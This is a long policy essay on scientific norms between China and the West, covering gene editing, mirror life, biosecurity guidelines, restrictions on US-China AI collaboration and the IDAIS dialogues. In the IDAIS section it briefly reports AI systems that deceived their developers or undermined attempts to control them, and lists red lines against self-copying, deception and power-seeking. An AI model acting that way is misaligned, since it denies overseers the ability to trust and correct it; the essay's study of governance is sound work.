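Scholars disagree about whether such conditional language encouraged He Jiankui. In 2017 a committee of the US academies concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria. He cited its report and told the organisers in Hong Kong that he had complied with all the criteria. Dickenson and Darnovsky (2019), in *Did a Permissive Scientific Culture Encourage the 'CRISPR babies' experiment?*, think the words and actions of American and British scientists may have led him to expect a welcome. Alta Charo, who helped write the report,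 doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him.

Charo is probably right that a flat prohibition would not have stopped He, who went ahead against the advice of nearly every expert he consulted. But it might have changed what those experts did. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, discouraged the experiment, then advised him to go through the proper ethical and regulatory steps. That advice makes sense only if scientists may do such an experiment under certain conditions. Under a flat prohibition, a colleague who heard of the plan would have had less excuse for leaving it to an ethics committee.

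### What China changed

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, as *Human genome editing* recounts. The court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because the 2003 guideline that prohibited his experiment carried no specific criminal penalty. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes how China then filled this gap. The Civil Code of 2020 included an article on research with human genes and embryos, and an amendment to the criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Since May 2026, the *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* from China's State Council (2025) has also placed trials that implant edited embryos under national supervision. It forbids trials of any technique that the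 state has banned or that raises "significant ethical issues".

The best evidence that the 2015 summit had an effect is a set of guidelines that a Chinese national ethics committee issued in July 2024. In Zou and colleagues' translation, the guidelines call clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible" and rule it out until scientists have weighed the risks, benefits and alternatives, resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness, and won "broad social consensus". These conditions match the summit's almost word for word. The scandal probably explains why China tightened its rules, since it gave officials reason to forbid edited babies even if no summit had taken place. But they are very unlikely to have arrived at the same phrases by chance. They may have taken them from the published statement or heard them from the Chinese scientists who helped write it.

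China also copied the summit's exception. Zou and colleagues find the new guidelines more supportive of innovation than earlier Chinese policy. Scientists elsewhere have moved in the same direction. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research changed its classification of heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted".

The norm did not stop He, but the response to his experiment strengthened it, especially in China. A 2020 survey of 96 countries found that 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. Scientists have also become more willing to criticise in public. After his release, He announced plans for a gene therapy for a muscle disease. BioGovernance Commons' *Looking Back into the Future* (2023), written by the organisers of a forum for Chinese and foreign researchers, reports that about 110 people, 70 of them in China, met to examine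 the plans and found little substance in them.

There have been few tests of compliance since 2018. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness but had not done so because the Russian authorities had not approved it, so his case is evidence of regulation more than of a shared norm. The US and China also had nothing to gain from He Jiankui's experiment. China could punish an individual who had embarrassed it, but it would find it much harder to punish a company whose dangerous AI model had put the country ahead.

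### The Tianjin guidelines

The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't set out how individual biologists should behave. In 2016 China and Pakistan proposed a model code of conduct to the treaty's members, based on a draft from Tianjin University. Five years later the university's biosafety centre rewrote it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. The network's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* describes two online workshops with about 20 experts in the spring of 2021, and "close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry.

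The three institutions finished their ten guidelines in July. Under them, scientists should obey the law, manage risks throughout a project, train their colleagues, and consider before publishing whether somebody could misuse a result, and institutions should oversee research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* presents them as material that each institution can adapt for new or existing codes of conduct. The guidelines don't name any forbidden experiments, so almost any well-run laboratory could claim that it already followed them.

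The two governments were quarrelling over the origins of Covid-19 at the time, as the South China Morning Post noted when a Chinese diplomat presented the guidelines in Geneva. Joint work between Chinese and American institutions therefore survived a bad period in relations, unlike the exchange between weapons laboratories in 1999. But this time both governments were in favour. China also had a reason to sponsor rules on biosecurity while foreigners suspected a laboratory in Wuhan, and it promptly sent the text to the UN. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021) mentions discussions among scientists from 21 countries. Working with Johns Hopkins probably did less to create the idea than to make a Chinese and Pakistani proposal one that Americans could endorse.

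The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines and encouraged its member academies to work them into national and institutional codes. In a later brief, it also argued that the treaty's members should endorse them. There is much less evidence that laboratories use them. A poster by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) lists conferences, an event alongside a treaty meeting, and endorsements from international scientific bodies under "dissemination". None of these shows that a laboratory cancelled or redesigned an experiment. A researcher could learn more by comparing universities' codes of conduct from before and after 2021, and by asking their safety officers which projects they had turned down.

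### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of most of them, such as right-handed DNA. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of some molecules, which may be useful as medicines. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of reversed molecules. Nobody has made one, but scientists fear that predators, immune systems and antibiotics could not stop it.

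In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that no one should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The group included Zhang Weiwen, from the Tianjin University centre that had worked on the biosecurity guidelines. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reports that the group also published a 299-page analysis and thought a mirror organism was probably at least a decade away. By October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including several who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria, agreed that nobody should. By then, a German government advisory committee had independently examined the analysis and supported its main findings.

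American and Chinese experts discussed the subject in Beijing the following month, at a Track II dialogue on biosecurity run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). The dialogue led to NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which makes seven recommendations, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It calls for national and international rules on mirror life while "reaffirming the shared view that such organisms should never be created".

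The statement's "never" is stronger than the "unless" scientists used in 2024, and it leaves no criteria that someone like He Jiankui could later claim to have met. But "reaffirming" is accurate, because Chinese and Western scientists had reached this view before the meeting in Beijing. The dialogue mainly spread the norm from biologists to people who work on arms control. Most of the statement also concerns misuse by non-state actors, which both governments already want to prevent.

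Only the two chairs of the dialogue signed the statement, and neither could commit a government. One of them, Jaime Yassif, has since left her post at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which plans to continue the dialogue. It should become clear fairly soon whether the agreement depended on her.

### Who has adopted the limit on mirror life

Research funders have gone further than governments. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to fund research aimed at creating mirror life or have told the scientists they support to avoid enabling it. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but it can't impose one.

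The Carnegie Endowment is now convening a group to recommend policy on mirror life. Chenli Liu, who heads a Shenzhen institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is one of the group's four chairs, and Zhang is a member. The norm therefore has supporters with some standing in Chinese science, though they serve in a personal capacity.

In July 2026 the U.S. government adopted a policy against federal funding for the riskiest biology. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that nobody should do some kinds of research "in any circumstance". Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy carries out an earlier presidential order and restricts dangerous gain-of-function research and certain international research. Americans had argued for years about gain-of-function research, which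 gives organisms new or stronger abilities, so the warning about mirror life was probably not the main reason for the policy.

### Where to stop

A biologist could work for years on parts of a mirror organism without intending to build one. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists would draw the red line at mirror versions of ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins. Mirror ribosomes could produce mirror proteins for research or medicine, but they would also be an important step towards a living mirror cell. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) finds near-agreement that mirror life should not be created, but much more difficulty in preventing it.

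Two reports seem to conflict over whether scientists have stopped trying to create mirror life. The scientists and policy experts writing in Think Global Health know of nobody who still aims to create it, and believe that all research with that goal has stopped. In the May newsletter *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?*, Anderson (2026) claims that the Chinese scientist who leads the field does not want to stop. Both could be right if that scientist wants to keep working on mirror molecules but has no plans to create a mirror organism.

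Some biologists gave up the goal of creating a mirror bacterium, which is some evidence of compliance because they had found the work worthwhile. But they gave up little, since a mirror bacterium was still a distant prospect and the Carnegie Endowment sees no substantial benefits in having one.

Outsiders would need a way to check that nobody was building a mirror organism. Nield (2026) reported in November, in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection would help if an organism escaped, but it might come too late to stop anyone from making one. Mirror ribosomes are likely to be an earlier and harder test of the norm, because a laboratory that stopped short of building them would give up a useful tool while its foreign competitors remained free to build it.

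## 2017 to 2026: Joint AI research, exchanges and the rules that restrict them

Chinese and American scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports more than 46,000 in a decade, using data from Georgetown University. A dialogue reaches a few dozen people at most, so joint research probably accounts for far more of the contact between the two countries' AI scientists. Joint research is also closer to what seemed to help in Kazakhstan and in the Indian factory, where people had to solve practical problems together. But most joint papers presumably have little to do with how a company should treat a dangerous model, and both governments have been making joint work harder.

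### What the co-authorship figures count

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers safety research separately. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and it stayed first through 2022, the last year with complete data. American researchers still wrote a large majority of their safety papers without a foreign co-author.

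These figures classify papers by where their authors work. A paper by two former classmates from Tsinghua University counts as a collaboration between the United States and China if one now works in California and the other in China. A paper by a Chinese doctoral student and an American professor at the same university does not, although they probably spend far more time together. The figures also don't measure how closely co-authors worked together. Some run experiments together for a year, while others exchange a data set and a few emails.

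Researchers can also write a safety paper together without working on a safety norm. For example, two researchers could publish a better way to catch harmful answers without discussing when a company should hold a model back. If laboratories in both countries instead ran the same safety test and compared results, a count of papers would not distinguish that work from any other joint project.

Newer figures suggest that joint AI work between China and the United States has stopped growing. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that this collaboration peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 13 leading AI conferences, where Chinese-US work made up about 12 percent of all international collaboration from 2020 to 2024, still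 the largest share of any pair of countries. In machine learning, it made up only about 8 percent, and international collaboration of all kinds fell sharply.

The study suggests that tension between the two governments caused the fall in machine learning, but this is a guess. The same data show the share of machine learning papers with at least one author from a company dropping to 11 percent in those years, which is hard to believe when companies were investing so heavily in the field. Missing records of authors' employers might therefore explain part of both declines.

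If the United States and China stopped collaborating on AI research, Chinese researchers would probably have fewer alternative partners than American researchers. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant research links with 46 countries and China with 17.

### Researchers who move

A doctorate abroad involves years of daily contact, the kind of large change that Meleady and colleagues associated with better attitudes. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 leading researchers from China working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere.

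The few who went back tend to be influential. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. A founder could bring a safety norm home and apply it without persuading anyone above him. But Sheehan and Zhuang did not ask what the returnees think about safety, and He Jiankui had also trained in the United States before he created gene-edited babies.

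Fewer Chinese researchers now seem to be going to the United States. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of leading researchers who worked at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent in samples from one top conference, and more of those who had grown up in China were staying there. Sheehan and Zhuang point to better jobs in China, and to visa delays and suspicion in the United States since 2018. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. If Fan and colleagues' experiment is a guide, such treatment could turn some of them against the United States.

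A computer scientist at an American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Ren Mengye of New York University said he saw "very few, if any," collaborations with China. His comment is one person's impression and doesn't fit the publication counts well. But the counts may not yet reflect a recent fall, because papers can appear long after the work on them began.

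### Which safety research rivals could share

People who oppose joint research with a rival worry that their country will lose an advantage. Bucknall and colleagues divide this worry into four risks. Safety research could make AI more capable everywhere, as happened when training models on human feedback improved both their performance and their safety. It could help a rival catch up if the rival learns more from it. It could expose secrets from other fields, because a team studying how AI might attack a power grid has to know how the grid works. And a partner could use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in software that both countries will use.

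They then judged four areas of research against each risk.

| Area of research | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
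| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a list of steps for a company whose model crosses a danger threshold. They rank highest because the people who draft them mostly write down what both sides already know.

Verification methods let one party check a specific claim by another, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. The inspector confirms what the other side has already declared, and so need not learn much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory using sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors might still notice other things inside a data centre, or a partner might build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Developing the tools in public and paying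 people who find flaws would make this harder to hide.

Evaluations measure what a model can do, and a good evaluator knows how to get the best performance out of it. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their systems. Infrastructure, such as a shared computing centre, is the least suitable area for cooperation because a partner could easily use it for something else.

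The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and several of the people who made them work for organisations that promote cooperation, including the Safe AI Forum. The ratings also leave out the benefits of each kind of research. A protocol that only records common knowledge may be safe to share because it changes so little. The lack of new content is less of a drawback for building norms, because a shared text can still show people that others accept a rule.

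The ratings are also limited because they mostly concern developing verification methods. Using those methods is harder, and the sealed seismic boxes, for example, failed to settle the dispute over test-ban inspections.

### A common protocol for testing

Chinese and American researchers might want a common protocol for deciding when a model's skill at cyberattacks should delay its release, as the IDAIS signatories proposed in London. A simple version could specify which kinds of attack to test, how many attempts to give the model and whom to tell about a bad result, and all four risks would be minimal.

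But a laboratory could follow this protocol and still get a reassuring result by testing its model half-heartedly. To prevent that, the protocol would have to say how testers should draw out a model's full ability, and a rival could use those instructions to improve its own models. Sharing the test questions would make results easier to compare, but realistic questions might reveal weaknesses in real computer systems. Testing each other's models directly would require each side to give the other access. Each of these additions would make the protocol more like the joint evaluations that Bucknall and colleagues rate as riskier.

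They suggest writing protocols in terms of outcomes instead of actions, which would help here. A protocol could require testers to match the skill and budget of a competent criminal, and let each laboratory write its own questions. Each side would then want to check the other's reported result without seeing the test, and researchers are already working on audits that would allow this.

The two sides could also practise working together on a less sensitive subject, such as whether a model gives false information more often in Chinese than in English. Researchers from each country would need the other's knowledge of language and culture, and neither would learn much that could help a weapons programme.

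### American restrictions

American rules mostly apply regardless of these differences between topics. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two of China's best, to a list of foreign institutions it considers a security risk. The list names 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). From the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon may not fund fundamental research done in collaboration with any of them, according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*. This rule would prohibit a Pentagon-funded study with Fudan on how to define an AI incident as well as one on making models more capable.

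In August the Pentagon gave 30 leading American universities two weeks to review their links with these institutions. It had also warned that working with an individual from one of them could harm a researcher's chances of federal funding. The University of Illinois told its researchers to "exercise extreme caution" before starting or continuing even informal collaborations, sharing data, or arranging for visiting scholars. *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) reports that Congress has discussed a wider ban on using federal research money for work with certain Chinese entities.

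The Pentagon says it wants to protect taxpayer-funded research from theft and unauthorised transfer. The worry is reasonable, given Hecker's view that Chinese weapons scientists learned a good deal from unclassified visits. China's commerce ministry replied that Washington had "overstretched the concept of national security" and put up discriminatory barriers (China Daily, *US urged to end research cooperation curbs*, 2026). Philip Altbach, who studies universities at Boston College, told Times Higher Education that the best policy would be to keep research ties with China and verify them.

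### Chinese restrictions

The Chinese government has mainly restricted the movement of people. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives against travelling to the United States because it feared leaks, theft and job offers, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. By May 2026 it reportedly required people doing strategically important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) attributes this to a Bloomberg report and notes that China has long held the passports of academics and of executives at state-owned companies.

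Since July, China has also restricted companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that in September China introduced exit bans for people it believes endanger its industrial or technological security. Officials also told some founders and executives that their spouses and children need approval to travel, according to the South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*. The rule on families suggests that officials fear these people will emigrate, not only that they will reveal too much at conferences.

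The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 seem less of an obstacle to science. The draft adds 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that it would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve defence or core government work. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would exempt foreigners' use of Chinese models through an online interface and technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

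Officials and experts quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) say China's draft revision of its export controls is meant to protect national security and core technologies while staying open to trade. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls the revision routine and not directed at any country. A leading DeepSeek researcher could therefore download a foreign paper on safety testing and publish a reply, but might need permission to fly to Singapore and discuss it.

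### The dispute over NeurIPS

Tens of thousands of AI researchers meet each year at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2025 it had more papers from China than from the United States. On 23 March 2026 the organisers published a handbook that appeared to bar every institution under American sanctions, including Huawei and SenseTime.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists, accused the NeurIPS conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). CAST announced a boycott that Friday, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

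The organisers reversed the rule after four days. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and said that, because of a misunderstanding with its lawyers, the handbook had linked to a sanctions database much broader than the law required. CAST still refused to count papers accepted in 2026 when assessing scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared this would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers.

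The organising committee still lists a member from Peking University, so not everyone withdrew. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, and the number of papers from Chinese institutions should roughly indicate how many researchers stayed away. Chinese scientific bodies have been asking the organisers of conferences in China how to compete with NeurIPS. If they succeed, researchers from the two countries will have fewer chances for unplanned meetings.

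### What remains of official support

Allport thought contact works better when authorities support it. The American and Chinese governments support some contact on AI. Their leaders agreed in September 2026 to hold an official dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). But scientists and engineers in both countries are more likely to notice the warnings about grants and travel. Ren says researchers worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". No rule mentioned here forbids such a talk, so researchers seem to be avoiding more contact than the rules require.

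The lack of support may not do much harm to the meetings that still take place. In Lowe's analysis, programmes that met all of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest. It probably does more harm by reducing the number of people who meet and giving governments more say over who does. A Chinese scientist who gets permission to travel may be well placed to influence policy at home, but foreigners will struggle to tell what the scientist really thinks, as they did with Soviet delegates at Pugwash. Students and ordinary engineers are less likely to get permission or to have an institution argue for them. Yet they are the ones who might have spent years abroad, and colleagues turn to some of them for advice.

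The US government could reduce this harm without giving up much by exempting research on protocols and some kinds of verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider the least risky areas. It would have to trust universities to describe their projects honestly, and those descriptions are harder to check than the name of a partner institution.

### Learning from papers and models

Scientists who can't meet can still read each other's work. AI researchers usually post a paper and its code online before a conference accepts it, so anyone can see it within a day. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* reports that the time a well-cited paper takes to collect 25 citations fell from about 1,150 days to about 700, and attributes much of the drop to early posting.

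Models cross borders too. Many American start-ups build on Kimi and on Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download, and the AI researcher Delip Rao told The Wire China that Chinese innovations have changed how the industry works. American researchers can run their own safety tests on these models without asking the makers, but Chinese researchers can't do the same with the leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't available to download.

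Safety practices may be spreading in this way as well. After AI companies signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set drafted by a think tank under China's industry ministry. The drafters could have worked from the published Seoul text alone, but officials and companies also met at the summits, so contact may also have mattered. Comparing the wording of the two documents would help show whether one influenced the other, as a similar comparison did for China's guidelines on gene editing.

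According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, leaders of AI companies in both countries have begun to speak in similar terms about preparing for much more capable AI. Its examples are Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu. The similarity is weak evidence that a norm can spread without contact, because Tang had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice. The three may also have reached similar views because they were building similar systems.

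Written work is probably enough to spread a method, since an engineer in Beijing can repeat a published safety test without knowing who designed it. It is less suited to persuading people that a rival will act on a bad result. Competitors can read a company's promises in its published safety policy, but to rely on them they would need evidence that the company had kept them when doing so hurt its business. Companies rarely publish the test results and internal arguments behind a decision to delay a model.

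## 2023 to 2026: Dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists

By the spring of 2024, China and Western countries had held eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI in about two years, two of which focused on the safety of the most capable models. Most such talks are private, but the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) publishes its statements and the names of the signatories. Outsiders can therefore see who agreed to what, and can estimate how much the signatories already agreed before they met.

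### The five IDAIS meetings

Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the partners were Russell's research centre, the non-profit FAR AI and the foundation that owns Ditchley Park.

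At the later meetings, participants discussed risks and policy, agreed on a statement and usually presented it to people with power. In Beijing in March 2024, they talked for a day and then met senior Chinese officials and chief executives. In Venice that September, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and a group of policymakers joined them. They met Chinese officials and technology executives again in Shanghai in July 2025. In April 2026, they met for three days at the Royal Society in London. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS.

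None of the five meetings took place in the United States, and IDAIS describes sessions with senior Chinese officials but none with serving American ones. If Evangelista's account of the Soviet Union also fits China, approaching a few leaders directly may be the best way to influence policy there. But participants still have to persuade American policymakers by other means, such as the event on Capitol Hill in April 2026.

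Someone who went to all five meetings would have spent about two weeks in them over two and a half years, less than the three weeks the teenagers in Maine spent together in a single summer. The organisers keep in touch with some participants between meetings. In March 2026, for example, the head of the Safe AI Forum took a delegation to Yao's college, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

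### What the signatories asked for

The Oxford signatories already agreed that governments should register all models above a certain level of capability and require independent audits of the leading developers. They also asked those developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The following May, 25 academics from China and the West, including Yao, estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concerned safety (University of Oxford, 2024). Publications and budgets are different measures, but spending a third on safety would have been a large increase.

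The Oxford signatories also wanted red lines. Developers would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy of it. The nineteen signatories agreed on all this at their first meeting, so most of them probably held similar views before they arrived.

The later meetings added detail. In Beijing the signatories listed the red lines they had left undefined in Oxford, with bans on self-copying, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. Under the Venice statement in Noema, developers would show their own governments that a system would not cross these red lines, and countries could deny market access to those who did not comply. By the Shanghai meeting, researchers had found AI systems that deceived their developers or undermined attempts to control them, so the signatories could discuss evidence as well as predictions.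 They asked for testing before release and monitoring after it.

This resembles the work on the sealed seismic boxes, in which people who already wanted a test ban tried to make one practical. Repeated meetings probably help with such work, because participants can continue from where they left off. A committee working by email might have done it too, though its members would perhaps have been less candid about what each side could accept.

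Unlike earlier statements, the London statement, which Tsinghua AIR reproduces, is mostly about criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons. It mentions loss of control only briefly. The signatories expected people with minimal resources to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They asked developers to give trusted defenders early access to new models and to check the identity of people who use the most dangerous ones. For models that anyone can download, they recommended research on removing hazardous biological knowledge from the training data.

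The change could be a response to events, since AI systems had begun to find weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. It could also reflect diplomacy, because Washington and Beijing both fear terrorists with such tools. These explanations fit less well with Yao and Zhang's demand to delay dangerous open-weight models, because a delay could hurt their own country's industry. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot depend heavily on releasing open-weight models.

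The idea of red lines has also spread beyond IDAIS. In September 2025 the journalist Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) at a United Nations meeting, and its supporters argued that only an international agreement could make AI safe. IDAIS may have helped make the phrase familiar, but campaigners had used it about other technologies for years.

### Who signed

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of each of the first four statements, usually with their employers. The lists contain 106 signatures from 58 people. (The biographies on IDAIS's website credit 33 people with signing in Venice, but the list under the Venice statement has 31 names, and the counts here use the lists.)

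| Meeting | Signatories | Based in China | Had signed before | Employed by a company building leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 19 | 4 | – | 0 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 11 | 16 | 2 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 21 | 2 |

The share of signatories who had signed an earlier statement rose from just under half in Beijing to about two thirds in Shanghai. Fourteen people signed at least three of the four statements, six of them based in China and eight elsewhere. Any two of these fourteen must have signed at least two of the same statements, so 48 pairs with one member from each side have had a reasonable chance to get to know each other.

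Signing the same statement doesn't prove that two people spent time together. The New York Times reporter Meaghan Tobin notes that Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, took part in the Venice meeting remotely. But 48 pairs is still a decent number of possible friendships, and one friendship kept Hecker and Hu talking for years. IDAIS increasingly brings back the same people. Judging by the Indian experiment with fixed and changing partners, this favours close ties over learning about the other side as a whole.

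The meetings have reached few people at the companies that build the leading models. Only five signatories on the four lists gave one as their employer: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu, Li Hang of ByteDance, Zhu Yibo of StepFun and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Of these, only Bowman signed twice. Nobody listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. The count leaves out a Shanghai signatory who advised xAI and an Oxford professor who also worked for Anthropic. Even so, the repeat participants are mostly professors and organisers, who cannot order a company to delay a release.

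State-backed research institutes are better represented. Three signatories came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also helped to host the 2025 meeting. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the laboratory's tests for extreme risks have come to resemble British and American ones, while Chinese laboratories in general knew about tests for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted them systematically. The dialogues may have contributed to this resemblance, but the laboratory could also have learned the methods from published papers, and organisers would naturally invite an institute already working on safety.

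### Who was already worried

In May 2023, five months before the Oxford meeting, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At least nine of the nineteen Oxford signatories signed it, including Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. At least 17 of the 58 people who signed any of the first four IDAIS statements also did. The center kept adding names after publication, so a few of them may have signed after meeting their foreign colleagues.

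Bowman is one of the 17. If he signed when the declaration came out, he was already worried about extreme risks before the Venice meeting. The meeting could still have changed his view of what a company should do about them, or of what Zhipu might do.

At least 14 of the 33 signatories based outside China had signed the declaration, but only three of the 25 based in China had, and Tang was not one of the three. The Chinese participants may have been less worried to begin with, which would have left more room for the meetings to change their views. Alternatively, a scientist in Beijing may have less to gain, and perhaps more to lose, by signing an American open letter. The Carnegie Endowment's account of Chinese scientists who were worried in the late 2010s supports the second explanation for some participants, but it's hard to say more without knowing what the others thought in 2023.

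Critics say that IDAIS gathers people who are already convinced, and they are largely right about its Western participants. But this matters less for norms than for attitudes, because two scientists may each favour a rule without knowing that the other does. The Center for AI Safety said that one purpose of its declaration was to make the number of worried experts common knowledge. A meeting can likewise strengthen a norm without changing anyone's opinion. To find out whether IDAIS has done this, an evaluator would have to ask participants before and after a meeting what they expect foreign laboratories to do, instead of how much they worry.

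### What researchers thought without meeting

Most AI researchers have never been to such a dialogue, so surveys can give some idea of how far the two countries' scientists would have agreed without one. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 authors from two leading conferences, conducted in 2019, four years before the first IDAIS meeting. It found that 68 percent wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, and 59 percent supported reviewing research before publication if it had some chance of doing harm, which is close to testing a model before release.

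In the same survey, respondents who took their first degree in China trusted both Chinese and Western technology companies more than those who studied in the United States did, and distinguished less between the two groups of companies. If dialogues are meant to reduce suspicion of the other side's laboratories, there may be more suspicion to reduce among Americans. But very few respondents were working in China, and Chinese graduates who move abroad may think better of Western companies than their classmates who stayed.

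Chinese scientists may be at least as worried about AI as Western ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey from the autumn of 2023 that asked researchers to estimate the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a comparable disaster. The median answer was 10 percent among those who had studied in Asia and 5 percent among those from North America and Europe. Asia includes many countries besides China, so this is only weak evidence about Chinese scientists.

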